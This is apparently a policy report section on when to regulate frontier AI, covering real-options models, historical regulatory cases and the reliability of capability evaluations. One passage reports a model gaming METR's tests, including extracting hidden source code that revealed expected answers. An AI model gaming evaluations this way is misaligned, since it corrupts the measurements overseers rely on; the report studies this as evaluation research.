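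In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) analyzes both steps together and observes that they "work in opposite directions". Money sunk into a policy is a reason to delay it, while permanent damage is a reason to hurry. In his basic model, a pollutant accumulates, the cost of the damage changes unpredictably over time, and society must choose when to end emissions permanently. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should act once the damage avoided equals the cost of the policy. Pindyck finds that under uncertainty the damage avoided must be γ/(γ − 1) times that cost, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 2, society should wait until the damage avoided is twice the cost of the policy.

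The model's strong support for waiting depends on its assumption that society can never recover the policy's cost or reverse the policy. There is much less reason to delay a law that a legislature can easily repeal. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. His finding concerns environmental policy, but it gives people who fear permanent AI laws a better argument than the US encryption controls do, since those were later abandoned.

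Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, remarks that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. It is more useful to ask how difficult it would be to restore the earlier position. This is easy for an online model, apart from any harm already done, but hard for published weights. Knowledge is similarly hard to take back. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models research as irreversible because people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how. The case for acting before the evidence arrives is therefore stronger for the release of weights than for an online service.

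### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting also assumes that a government will still be able to act when the evidence arrives. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people know too little about a young technology's harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, companies and customers have come to depend on the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the internet as an example of early technical decisions that persisted despite emerging risks.

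*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that late regulation has worked better in the past than the dilemma suggests. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they made manufacturers clean them up, but the rules did catch up. It helped that the chemistry of the exhaust was familiar, even though the cars were new. The article warns that catching up counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse first. It finds control hardest where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which describes general-purpose AI models fairly well.

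Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, and a range of technical options so that society did not rely on any one. He did not conclude that governments should always act early. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, argues that waiting preserves a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, faces a limited loss in the meantime and still has a meaningful decision to make. A legislature that expects to be gridlocked in three years does not meet the first condition.

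### An invented example

A made-up case shows how these considerations combine. Suppose officials are considering a rule for a new kind of AI model over the next T = 5 years. There is a chance p = 0.2 that the risk is severe, in which case the model causes harm of H = $60 billion a year. Otherwise it causes none. A rule that prevents all the harm costs C = $10 billion a year.

Without a rule, the expected harm is 0.2 × 60 = 12 a year, or 60 over the whole period. Regulating at once costs 50. If officials had to choose today and could never revisit the decision, they should therefore regulate, though the margin is narrow.

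They could instead run a test that takes d years and adopt the rule only if the result is bad. The test catches a severe risk with probability s and gives a false alarm with probability f. The expected cost is

pHd + [p(sC + (1 − s)H) + (1 − p)fC](T − d)

The first term is the harm suffered while the test runs. The bracket is the yearly cost afterwards. If the risk is severe, society pays for the rule when the test detects the risk and suffers the harm when it doesn't. If there is no risk, society pays only for rules adopted after false alarms.

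With a perfect test that takes d years, the total cost is 10 + 10d. An instant result would cut the cost from 50 to 10, so the information is worth 40. Each year of waiting reduces that value by 10, leaving nothing after four years. Officials should therefore wait for a perfect test that takes two years, but not for one that takes more than four.

The less accurate a test is, the shorter the wait it justifies. If the false alarm rate is 10%, a test that catches 70% of severe risks is worth waiting up to about 3.4 years for, and one that catches 40% is worth up to about 1.9 years. A test that catches 28% or less isn't worth any wait, because even a reassuring result would leave the risk high enough to justify the rule. The real error rates of tests for dangerous AI capabilities are disputed, so officials can't simply look up which of these cases applies.

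| Expected cost if officials wait | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, constant harm | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Test catches 70%, constant harm | 35.2 | 41.4 | 47.6 | 53.8 |
| Test catches 40%, constant harm | 47.2 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 56.8 |
| Perfect test, severe harm doubles yearly | 12 | 18 | 32 | 62 |

In the last row, severe harm starts at 20 a year and doubles annually, as it might if models improved quickly. The first year of waiting adds little to the total, but extending the wait to two years adds 6, to three years another 14, and to four years another 30. A three-year test is still better than regulating at once, but a four-year test is worse than having no test.

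Fast growth also weakens the case for starting the rule immediately. Expected harm is 4 in the first year and 8 in the second, both less than the rule's yearly cost of 10. Without any testing, officials would do best to pass a rule that takes effect in the third year, for a total of 42 in expected harm and rule costs. The perfect test lowers that total only if it takes no more than about three years and four months.

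### Regulating while the test runs

The figure of 50 for regulating at once is based on the rule staying in force for five years whatever anyone learns. If harm is again constant, and officials adopt the rule, run the perfect test anyway and repeal the rule if the result is reassuring, the cost falls to 10 + 8d for a test lasting d years. This is less than the cost of waiting for the same test, however long it takes, because the rule costs 10 a year during the test and the unregulated risk costs 12. For a three-year test, the total is 34 instead of 40.

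However, the legislature might not repeal the rule even after a reassuring result. Let r be the chance that the rule survives such a result. Waiting is better if r is greater than d/(4(5 − d)). This threshold is about 6% for a one-year test and about 38% for a three-year test, so the fear that laws are hard to repeal is a good reason to wait for a quick test but a much weaker reason to wait for a slow one.

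Harm can outlast the waiting period in the same way. Suppose developers publish model weights during a three-year test, and a later rule cannot stop some share of the harm. If that share exceeds about 42%, even a permanent rule adopted at the start would have cost less than waiting.

Regulating first can also block the evidence that regulators need. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, where time alone reveals the dangers, from learning by doing, where people find out only by developing or deploying the technology further. A ban stops learning by doing, so they propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose herself given the current evidence, and decides how quickly to raise it as more evidence arrives.

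The company may know more than the regulator does. If it doesn't, it goes up to the cap, and society gets the outcome the regulator would have chosen. If it holds back, it does so to be able to stop if bad news arrives. The model assumes that the company feels the harms less than the public does, or gains more from success, so caution that suits the company is also good for the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn. They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to keep. The proof requires a regulator who can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly, which is a lot to ask because training compute is such a rough measure of danger.

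### Paying for a faster test

Officials can also try to shorten the wait. In the earlier example where they test first, harm is constant, and a perfect test takes three years, the total cost is 40. If requiring developers to report their internal results costs 1 a year and cuts the test to one year, waiting costs 20 and five years of reporting cost 5, so the total falls to 25.

The duty would be worth its cost if it shortened the test by more than six months. Casper and colleagues warn that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather, which in this example means a larger d. The saving comes entirely from deciding earlier, so if nobody reads the reports, the duty adds 5 to the total cost and saves nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes much the same point about corporate pilots, which have value only because they change what the firm can do when it later decides.

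### What drives the answer

The result depends most on p, the number people are least likely to agree on. With these costs and a perfect test, the longest worthwhile wait in years is (1 − p)/p, the odds against the risk being severe. That is four years at p = 0.2 and one year at p = 0.5. If p is below one in six, the rule costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent, so officials would not adopt it on present evidence and would lose nothing by waiting. Two people who disagree only about p could therefore disagree about whether to wait one year or all five.

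A small chance of catastrophe also shortens the longest worthwhile wait. If a severe risk carried an additional 1% chance each year of a loss of 5,000, the expected yearly harm would rise from 60 to 110 and the longest worthwhile wait would fall from four years to two. Even these averages may understate the harm of waiting, because better evidence cannot help a society after a loss from which it cannot recover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence on severe harms, but allows some risks to be deferred if safety research speeds up in the meantime.

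That research uses resources. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models developers who build safety knowledge with the same computing power that they use to advance the frontier. The invented example assumes that the test uses no resources and takes a fixed amount of time, but in practice the resources and time it needs depend on how much of that computing power someone sets aside for safety.

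But if companies evade the rule so much that it prevents less than five-sixths of the harm, waiting for the test is better than adopting the rule first. Weak enforcement is therefore a reason to delay the rule as well as a reason to strengthen enforcement.

The example also adds costs that fall on different people. Developers would bear much of the rule's cost of 10 a year, while the public would suffer most of the 60 in harm. A developer that bore the whole cost of the rule and none of the harm would prefer to wait no matter how long the test took.

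## What happened when other fields studied a risk before regulating it?

Unlike the test in the invented example, the US government's study of acid rain did not end on time, and officials did not act on its result. Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls in rain and snow, often far away. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research effort, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), to find out how much damage acid rain did and what the government should do about it.

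### Ten years of research on acid rain

Federal agencies ran the US acid rain research programme, NAPAP, and controlled its findings. *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (Peterson and Shriner, 2004) counts 13 agencies. *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (Schindler, 1992) reports that the programme cost $570 million and involved more than 3,000 scientists. Schindler, a Canadian ecologist, was one of the programme's harshest critics, so his judgements warrant more caution than his figures.

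Researchers already knew that acid rain was harmful when NAPAP began. By 1972 they had shown that it was widespread in North America and was devastating fish. The United States and Canada had also signed a memorandum, quoted by the National Academies, saying they were "convinced" that the best remedy was to reduce the pollution. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, instead kept increasing spending on research. According to Schindler, officials used the slogan "not enough is known" both to justify the spending and to delay controls.

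The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) was meant to compare policies as well as study lakes and forests, and it planned assessments for decision-makers in 1985, 1987 and 1989. But a new director shifted the focus to natural science, and the programme disbanded its assessment group, according to *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997). The first assessment came out two years late. *Management of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program* (Peach, 1987), testimony from Congress's audit office, blamed the delay on the director's decision to rework the draft, a shortage of staff and a slow review. The testimony also said that NAPAP had cut back its legally required work on economic effects and had decided against an independent scientific committee.

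*Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, published in the journal Science, reported that the summary of that first assessment gave the impression that there was "not much to worry about". One reason was that NAPAP treated a lake as damaged only if its pH was below 5, although published studies had found biological damage below pH 6. Water at pH 5 is ten times as acidic as water at pH 6. Schindler's team had acidified an experimental lake from pH 6.5 to about 5.05, a change that he says eliminates 30 to 35% of a lake's species. NAPAP would have classed that lake as undamaged. A NAPAP representative later retracted the summary before Congress, and the final report, more than 6,000 pages long, accepted the threshold of pH 6.

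NAPAP's final assessment came too late for the law it was supposed to inform. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million tons a year and let power companies trade pollution allowances. One congressional staff member called the assessment "totally irrelevant" to those amendments. Pielke and Betsill think this is misleading as a verdict on the whole programme, which produced information that was useful elsewhere, but they conclude that the programme influenced the 1990 debate only indirectly and unsystematically. Kulp, who had directed NAPAP until 1987, by then described the bills before Congress as a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars, but Congress passed the amendments anyway. The change of president affected the timing more than any finding did, since George H. W. Bush proposed controls after Reagan had resisted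 them.

This also makes it hard to blame the research for the whole delay. Without NAPAP, the Reagan administration might have found another reason to wait. The programme did produce some useful results. Many people had feared that acid rain was slowing forest growth, but Peterson and Shriner report that most experts close to the data came to see drought as the main cause. NAPAP's survey of lakes and streams later served as the baseline for judging whether the 1990 law worked.

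The law exceeded its emission goals at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. So after a decade of study, Congress still had a poor idea of what controls would cost, which was one of the main things it needed to know, and it found out by regulating. NAPAP (2011) later reported that the cuts were still too small for many sensitive forests, lakes and streams to recover fully.

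### A criterion written in advance

Congress handled ozone depletion, another air pollution problem, differently. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The science was still uncertain, but in August 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it found "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangers public health or welfare.

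The EPA made such a finding in October 1980 and proposed freezing CFC production, but the next administration did not act on it. Two members of Congress tried to delete the criterion and keep only the research. Their attempt failed, even though a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study helped their case by suggesting that the threat was somewhat smaller than people had thought. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984, and in a 1985 settlement the agency agreed to support the international negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

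Pielke and Betsill credit the 1977 criterion with breaking the deadlock. Once the EPA had acknowledged the danger, it could not simply withdraw its finding, because a court could have demanded evidence that CFCs were safe. Scientific uncertainty, which had been a reason for delay in the acid rain debate, now made delay harder to defend. But it took a lawsuit to enforce the criterion, and several years passed before one was brought. Pielke and Betsill also acknowledge that CFCs were easier to regulate than sulphur, because only a few large companies made them and effective substitutes were available.

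### Saccharin

A criterion can also force regulators to act on weak evidence. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after rats that ate large amounts developed bladder cancer. According to American Heritage, the agency said it had no choice because the law required it to ban any food additive linked with cancer. Unlike the ozone criterion, the food law left almost no room for judgement about danger to people.

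After a public outcry, Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977). For 18 months, the government could not restrict saccharin solely on the basis of existing studies, though a new study could still justify action. The health secretary had to ask the National Academy of Sciences to conduct further studies at government expense, and had to report the results to Congress within 12 months for saccharin and 15 months for wider questions about cancer-causing substances in food. Meanwhile, foods containing saccharin had to carry a warning that it caused cancer in laboratory animals.

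But the act did not specify which results would lead to a ban and which would clear saccharin. Congress repeatedly renewed the 18-month suspension, and interest faded in the 1980s as another sweetener, aspartame, came onto the market. Scientists eventually found that crystals in the rats' bladders had caused the tumours through irritation, and that people had no comparable mechanism. The government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and that December President Clinton signed a law ending the warning label, according to Food Engineering. In CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, a consumer group's director objected to the delisting, citing a human study that had found a correlation with bladder cancer and a 1997 vote in which government advisers opposed delisting by four to three.

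Waiting turned out well, because a ban would have taken a popular product off the market for a risk that mostly disappeared on closer study. But Congress did not know this in 1977, and the same renewals would have kept a dangerous sweetener on sale. The label lasted 23 years, even though the act let the health secretary remove it by regulation as knowledge changed, which offers some support for the fear that rules are hard to repeal.

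### Who loses when data are missing?

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main US chemicals law, put the burden of producing evidence on the EPA, the party least able to produce it. The law allowed about 62,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market without new safety tests. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but usually had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without test data. By 2005 it had ordered tests on fewer than 200. Manufacturers could therefore keep selling chemicals they knew little about, and had little reason to learn more.

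Even extensive evidence was sometimes not enough to secure regulation. After ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 to phase out nearly all uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer. A court struck down most of the rule in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk. The EPA completed no other ban of this kind under the original law, which Congress rewrote in 2016 to let the agency order tests more easily.

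The 1976 law sometimes worked. Pielke and Betsill note that the EPA used it in 1978 to ban CFCs from most spray cans. By then, university scientists had already produced the evidence, and manufacturers had substitutes. The law worked worst when the EPA had to get evidence from companies that benefited from the lack of it.

The European Union had a similar problem with about 100,000 older substances, of which officials had chosen only 141 for priority assessment. Its REACH regulation, which entered into force in 2007, reversed the incentive. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety information to sell it legally. Larger quantities require more information. The EU phased in the duty for existing substances, with deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. Before the law passed, the European Commission estimated that it would cost chemical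 companies and their customers between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion.

REACH produced files on more than 20,000 substances, but many were poor. Checks by the European Chemicals Agency often found required safety data missing, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of files that the agency must check from 5% to 20%. Because companies can't sell a substance without a file, they have a strong reason to submit one, but they have much less reason to make it good. Officials must still decide separately whether to restrict a registered substance, so REACH resembles the second order in the table of policy sequences, in which a duty to provide evidence comes before substantive rules.

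### Restrict first, then relax

Biologists reversed the usual order by restricting some research on recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, before they understood its risks. In July 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments because the altered bacteria might spread disease. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These prohibited some experiments and required containment for others, with stricter containment for greater suspected hazards.

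Research then continued under the restrictions, including research into the hazard itself. In one test, government scientists in a maximum-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice were far less likely to become infected than mice that received the virus directly. NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the experiments they once covered. The main drawback was probably the delay of a year or two to the affected experiments, rather than the money spent on safety tests.

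Two features made the restrictions easier to lift than the saccharin label. NIH could amend its own guidelines, and there was no statute to repeal because Congress had passed none of the several bills it considered in 1977. The restricted researchers also wanted reassuring evidence and had the skills to produce it. This helped learning but weakened oversight, because the researchers who judged the danger were often the ones who wanted to do the experiments, and NIH both funded and supervised them. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, though companies generally followed them voluntarily.

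### Telling study from delay

Tobacco companies had the opposite incentive. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer mounted, they promised to support research and set up a joint committee to fund it. Over the following decades they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research while publicly insisting that the question was still open. A tobacco executive wrote in an internal document in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Congress required warning labels from 1966 but did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009, three years after a federal judge found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. Casper and colleagues accuse AI companies of following the same strategy, but outsiders could prove the tobacco companies' intent only after lawsuits had opened their files. Comparing how each period of study worked is more practical than trying to prove intent.

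| Case | Rule during the study | Who controlled the evidence | What ended the wait | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain, 1980–1990 | No new sulphur limits | Federal agencies | A president who backed controls | Tradable emission limits |
| Ozone, 1974–1987 | Ban on most spray-can uses from 1978 | Public agencies and university scientists | A lawsuit and international talks | Montreal Protocol |
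| Saccharin, 1977–2000 | Warning label | Mostly public scientific bodies | Later research removed much of the concern | No ban; label removed |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Existing chemicals stayed on sale | Mostly manufacturers | Congress rewrote the law | Easier orders to test |
| EU chemicals, since 2007 | No sale without registration | Manufacturers, who must submit it | Deadlines up to 2018 | Separate restrictions on some substances |
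| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to early 1980s | A pause, then containment | Researchers and their public funder | Reassuring experiments | Looser guidelines |
| Tobacco, 1954–2009 | Warning labels from 1966 | Companies controlled much of it | Lawsuits and a new law | FDA regulation |

The rule in force during the study seems to matter most, because it determines who wants the study to finish. Biologists couldn't do certain experiments and European chemical companies couldn't sell their products until there was evidence, while American chemical companies and power stations could carry on as before. The interim rule doesn't have to be a ban, but the saccharin case suggests that a warning label alone may put little pressure on anyone.

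Deadlines did little by themselves. NAPAP missed the first of its three planned assessments by two years and never produced the other two as planned, while Congress kept extending the suspension for saccharin. The ozone law worked better because it required the agency to act on a finding, and people outside government could sue if it didn't. Other laws go further and bring a rule into effect when the regulator misses a deadline.

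Independent checking also mattered. NAPAP's misleading threshold did not last because scientists in Canada, Scandinavia and American universities had their own measurements. These are only a few well-known cases, and other factors also affected each outcome. For example, the ozone criterion might have achieved much less if CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal.

Better evidence would not have settled every dispute. Peach warned in 1987 that Congress would probably have to decide what to do about acid rain despite uncertainty, because reliable data on some effects might never become available and the decision also depended on values. The Forest Service thought it might need 20 to 30 years of monitoring to establish trends in forest health.

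### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A 20-year study can still be useful if what it measures stays the same. Sulphur dioxide had the same chemistry in 1990 as in 1980, so NAPAP's early measurements remained relevant even when its reports were late. But AI developers replace their leading models within months. A two-year delay was embarrassing for NAPAP, but the same delay could leave an AI regulator with a careful study of a model that few people still use.

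The saccharin researchers also had a narrow question to answer, whether one substance caused cancer in people. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice or help plan an attack, and researchers who find one use safe still know little about the others. Recombinant DNA is a closer parallel because it was also a general technique. But NIH could sort experiments by the organisms involved and how well a laboratory contained them, and there is no equally settled way to sort the possible uses of a frontier model.

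Having few frontier AI developers makes them easier for a regulator to watch, just as it helped that few companies made CFCs. But it also makes evidence harder to get. Schindler and his colleagues could measure a lake's acidity without a power company's permission, whereas outside researchers cannot test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them or the law requires it. The independent checking that corrected NAPAP would therefore be hardest to reproduce before release, when an early warning would be most useful.

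### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

Many proposals to license frontier models take drug approval as their example. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that the comparison has rested on "vague metaphors". They define approval regulation as a system that requires a company to test its product and lets a regulator use the results to block the company's next step. Under this definition, a duty to report test results does not qualify if the regulator cannot block release, nor does a licence that requires no testing.

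For drugs, this system depends on conditions that are easy to take for granted. A drug is an identifiable molecule, so results from thousands of patients concern the same product. Researchers know many of the ways drugs cause harm, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they occur. The regulator can see which companies are running trials, and a company that wants to sell future drugs has reason to keep the regulator's trust. Doctors, insurers and courts also help control what happens after approval.

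Carpenter and Ezell find several of these conditions weak or missing for AI. Users and companies can retrain a model or attach new tools to it, which may change its risks, and it is unclear how much change should make it a new product that needs fresh approval. Some serious harms have no past record for estimating their probability, and testers may not think of others. Someone can steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused, so checks that begin only at release may come too late for AI. A regulator may also be unable to see all of a developer's tests or stop development in another country.

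The comparison can also make drug regulation look better than it is. A regulator has much less leverage over a company once it has approved the company's product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that AI approval is impossible. The FDA's powers took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them after they went on sale, but did not require approval beforehand. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Advances in pharmacology and statistics made these stricter rules workable. This history supports starting with lighter legal duties and strengthening them as tests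 improve, more than it supports delaying all binding rules until the tests are ready. But much of the learning followed disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that a gradual approach may fail if the most severe harms from AI are hard to recover from.

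## Are today's evaluations good enough to base a legal rule on?

American drug law grew stricter as scientists learned to measure what drugs do, so how strict a law on frontier AI can sensibly be depends partly on how well testers can measure models now. A test has to be better when a legal limit depends on it. The breath test for drink-driving illustrates the standard. Breath alcohol tracks blood alcohol, so the test is valid, meaning that it measures what the law restricts. Two machines give similar readings, and courts know roughly how far a reading can be off. Drivers can do little to lower their readings. A limit set this year will mean the same thing in ten years, because alcohol will not have changed.

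A capability threshold in law needs an evaluation that is valid, repeatable and hard to game, has a known error rate, and stays useful for longer than it takes to make the rule. The best-known evaluations of frontier models lack several of these properties.

### Three readings for one model

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, publishes a widely cited measure of AI capability called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. It describes how hard the task is, not how long the model runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, run the model six times on each one, and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

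p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. The table compares the three results with two earlier ones, from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

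| Model and scoring | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | about 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 880 |
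| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | not given | not given |

Suppose a law restricted every model with a horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would escape the restriction under METR's standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure, but would face it if cheating attempts were counted as successes or discarded. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although a cyber evaluator would want to know that it can find a hole in a computer system. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. A statute would have to pick one method, and developers would have good reason to argue about the choice.

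METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That is a sensible expert judgement, but a company would have plenty of grounds to challenge it in court. METR also warned the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR says that the company's review did not change its conclusions.

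The wide ranges come partly from a shortage of hard tasks. If a model solves nearly everything, testers learn little about its upper limit. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee). METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A model just over a legal limit in February could have been under it a month later without having changed.

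METR has since added much longer tasks, but its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Does a high score mean a dangerous model?

A precise score is of little use to a regulator if it measures the wrong thing. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, which is rarely true of professional work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived, and the sample of human testers too small and biased, to support conclusions about jobs or catastrophes. METR itself reports that models do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research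 than extrapolations of METR's results suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

METR's November update supports part of this criticism. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator worried about automated AI research needs to know how well models make this kind of judgement, as well as how well they code.

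Even within software, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If legislators set graduated duties at evenly spaced horizons, some steps would represent a much larger gain in capability than others.

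AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that testers let a model attack, come closer to the harm that a law would target. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

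The range has no active defenders, however, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that some sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on various cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because attackers may need time to learn what a model can do.

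### A trial with real people

The gap between tests and reality is clearest in biology. According to AISI, models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on written biology questions and are fast catching up in chemistry, where the human experts scored 48%, compared with 38% in biology. But AISI adds that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this knowledge beginners can put into practice.

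Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 along with the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

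The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

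The participants were not determined attackers either. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's more worrying conclusion that some of the barriers that keep risky research in specialists' hands "are eroding". An official might have restricted the models of 2025 if they relied on written questions, but would probably have left them alone if they relied on the trial's main result.

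Hong and colleagues at least calculated how likely they were to miss an effect. For a legal rule, that probability matters more than a precise score. METR and AISI publish ranges around many of their estimates, but those ranges do not give the chance that a dangerous model will look safe.

### Faulty answer keys

Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was for a time one of the main measures of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.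 Because faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, no fixed adjustment could correct the scores.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI, which maintains it, published a corrected version in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Neither benchmark tests for dangerous abilities, and no law bases a threshold on either. But specialists had studied both for a long time before the scale of the problems became clear. Tests of dangerous biology or hacking must stay partly secret to keep them out of training data and avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, so fewer people can check them for mistakes. A legal threshold based on a test would need a way to correct the test and to deal with companies that were wrongly restricted or cleared because of its errors.

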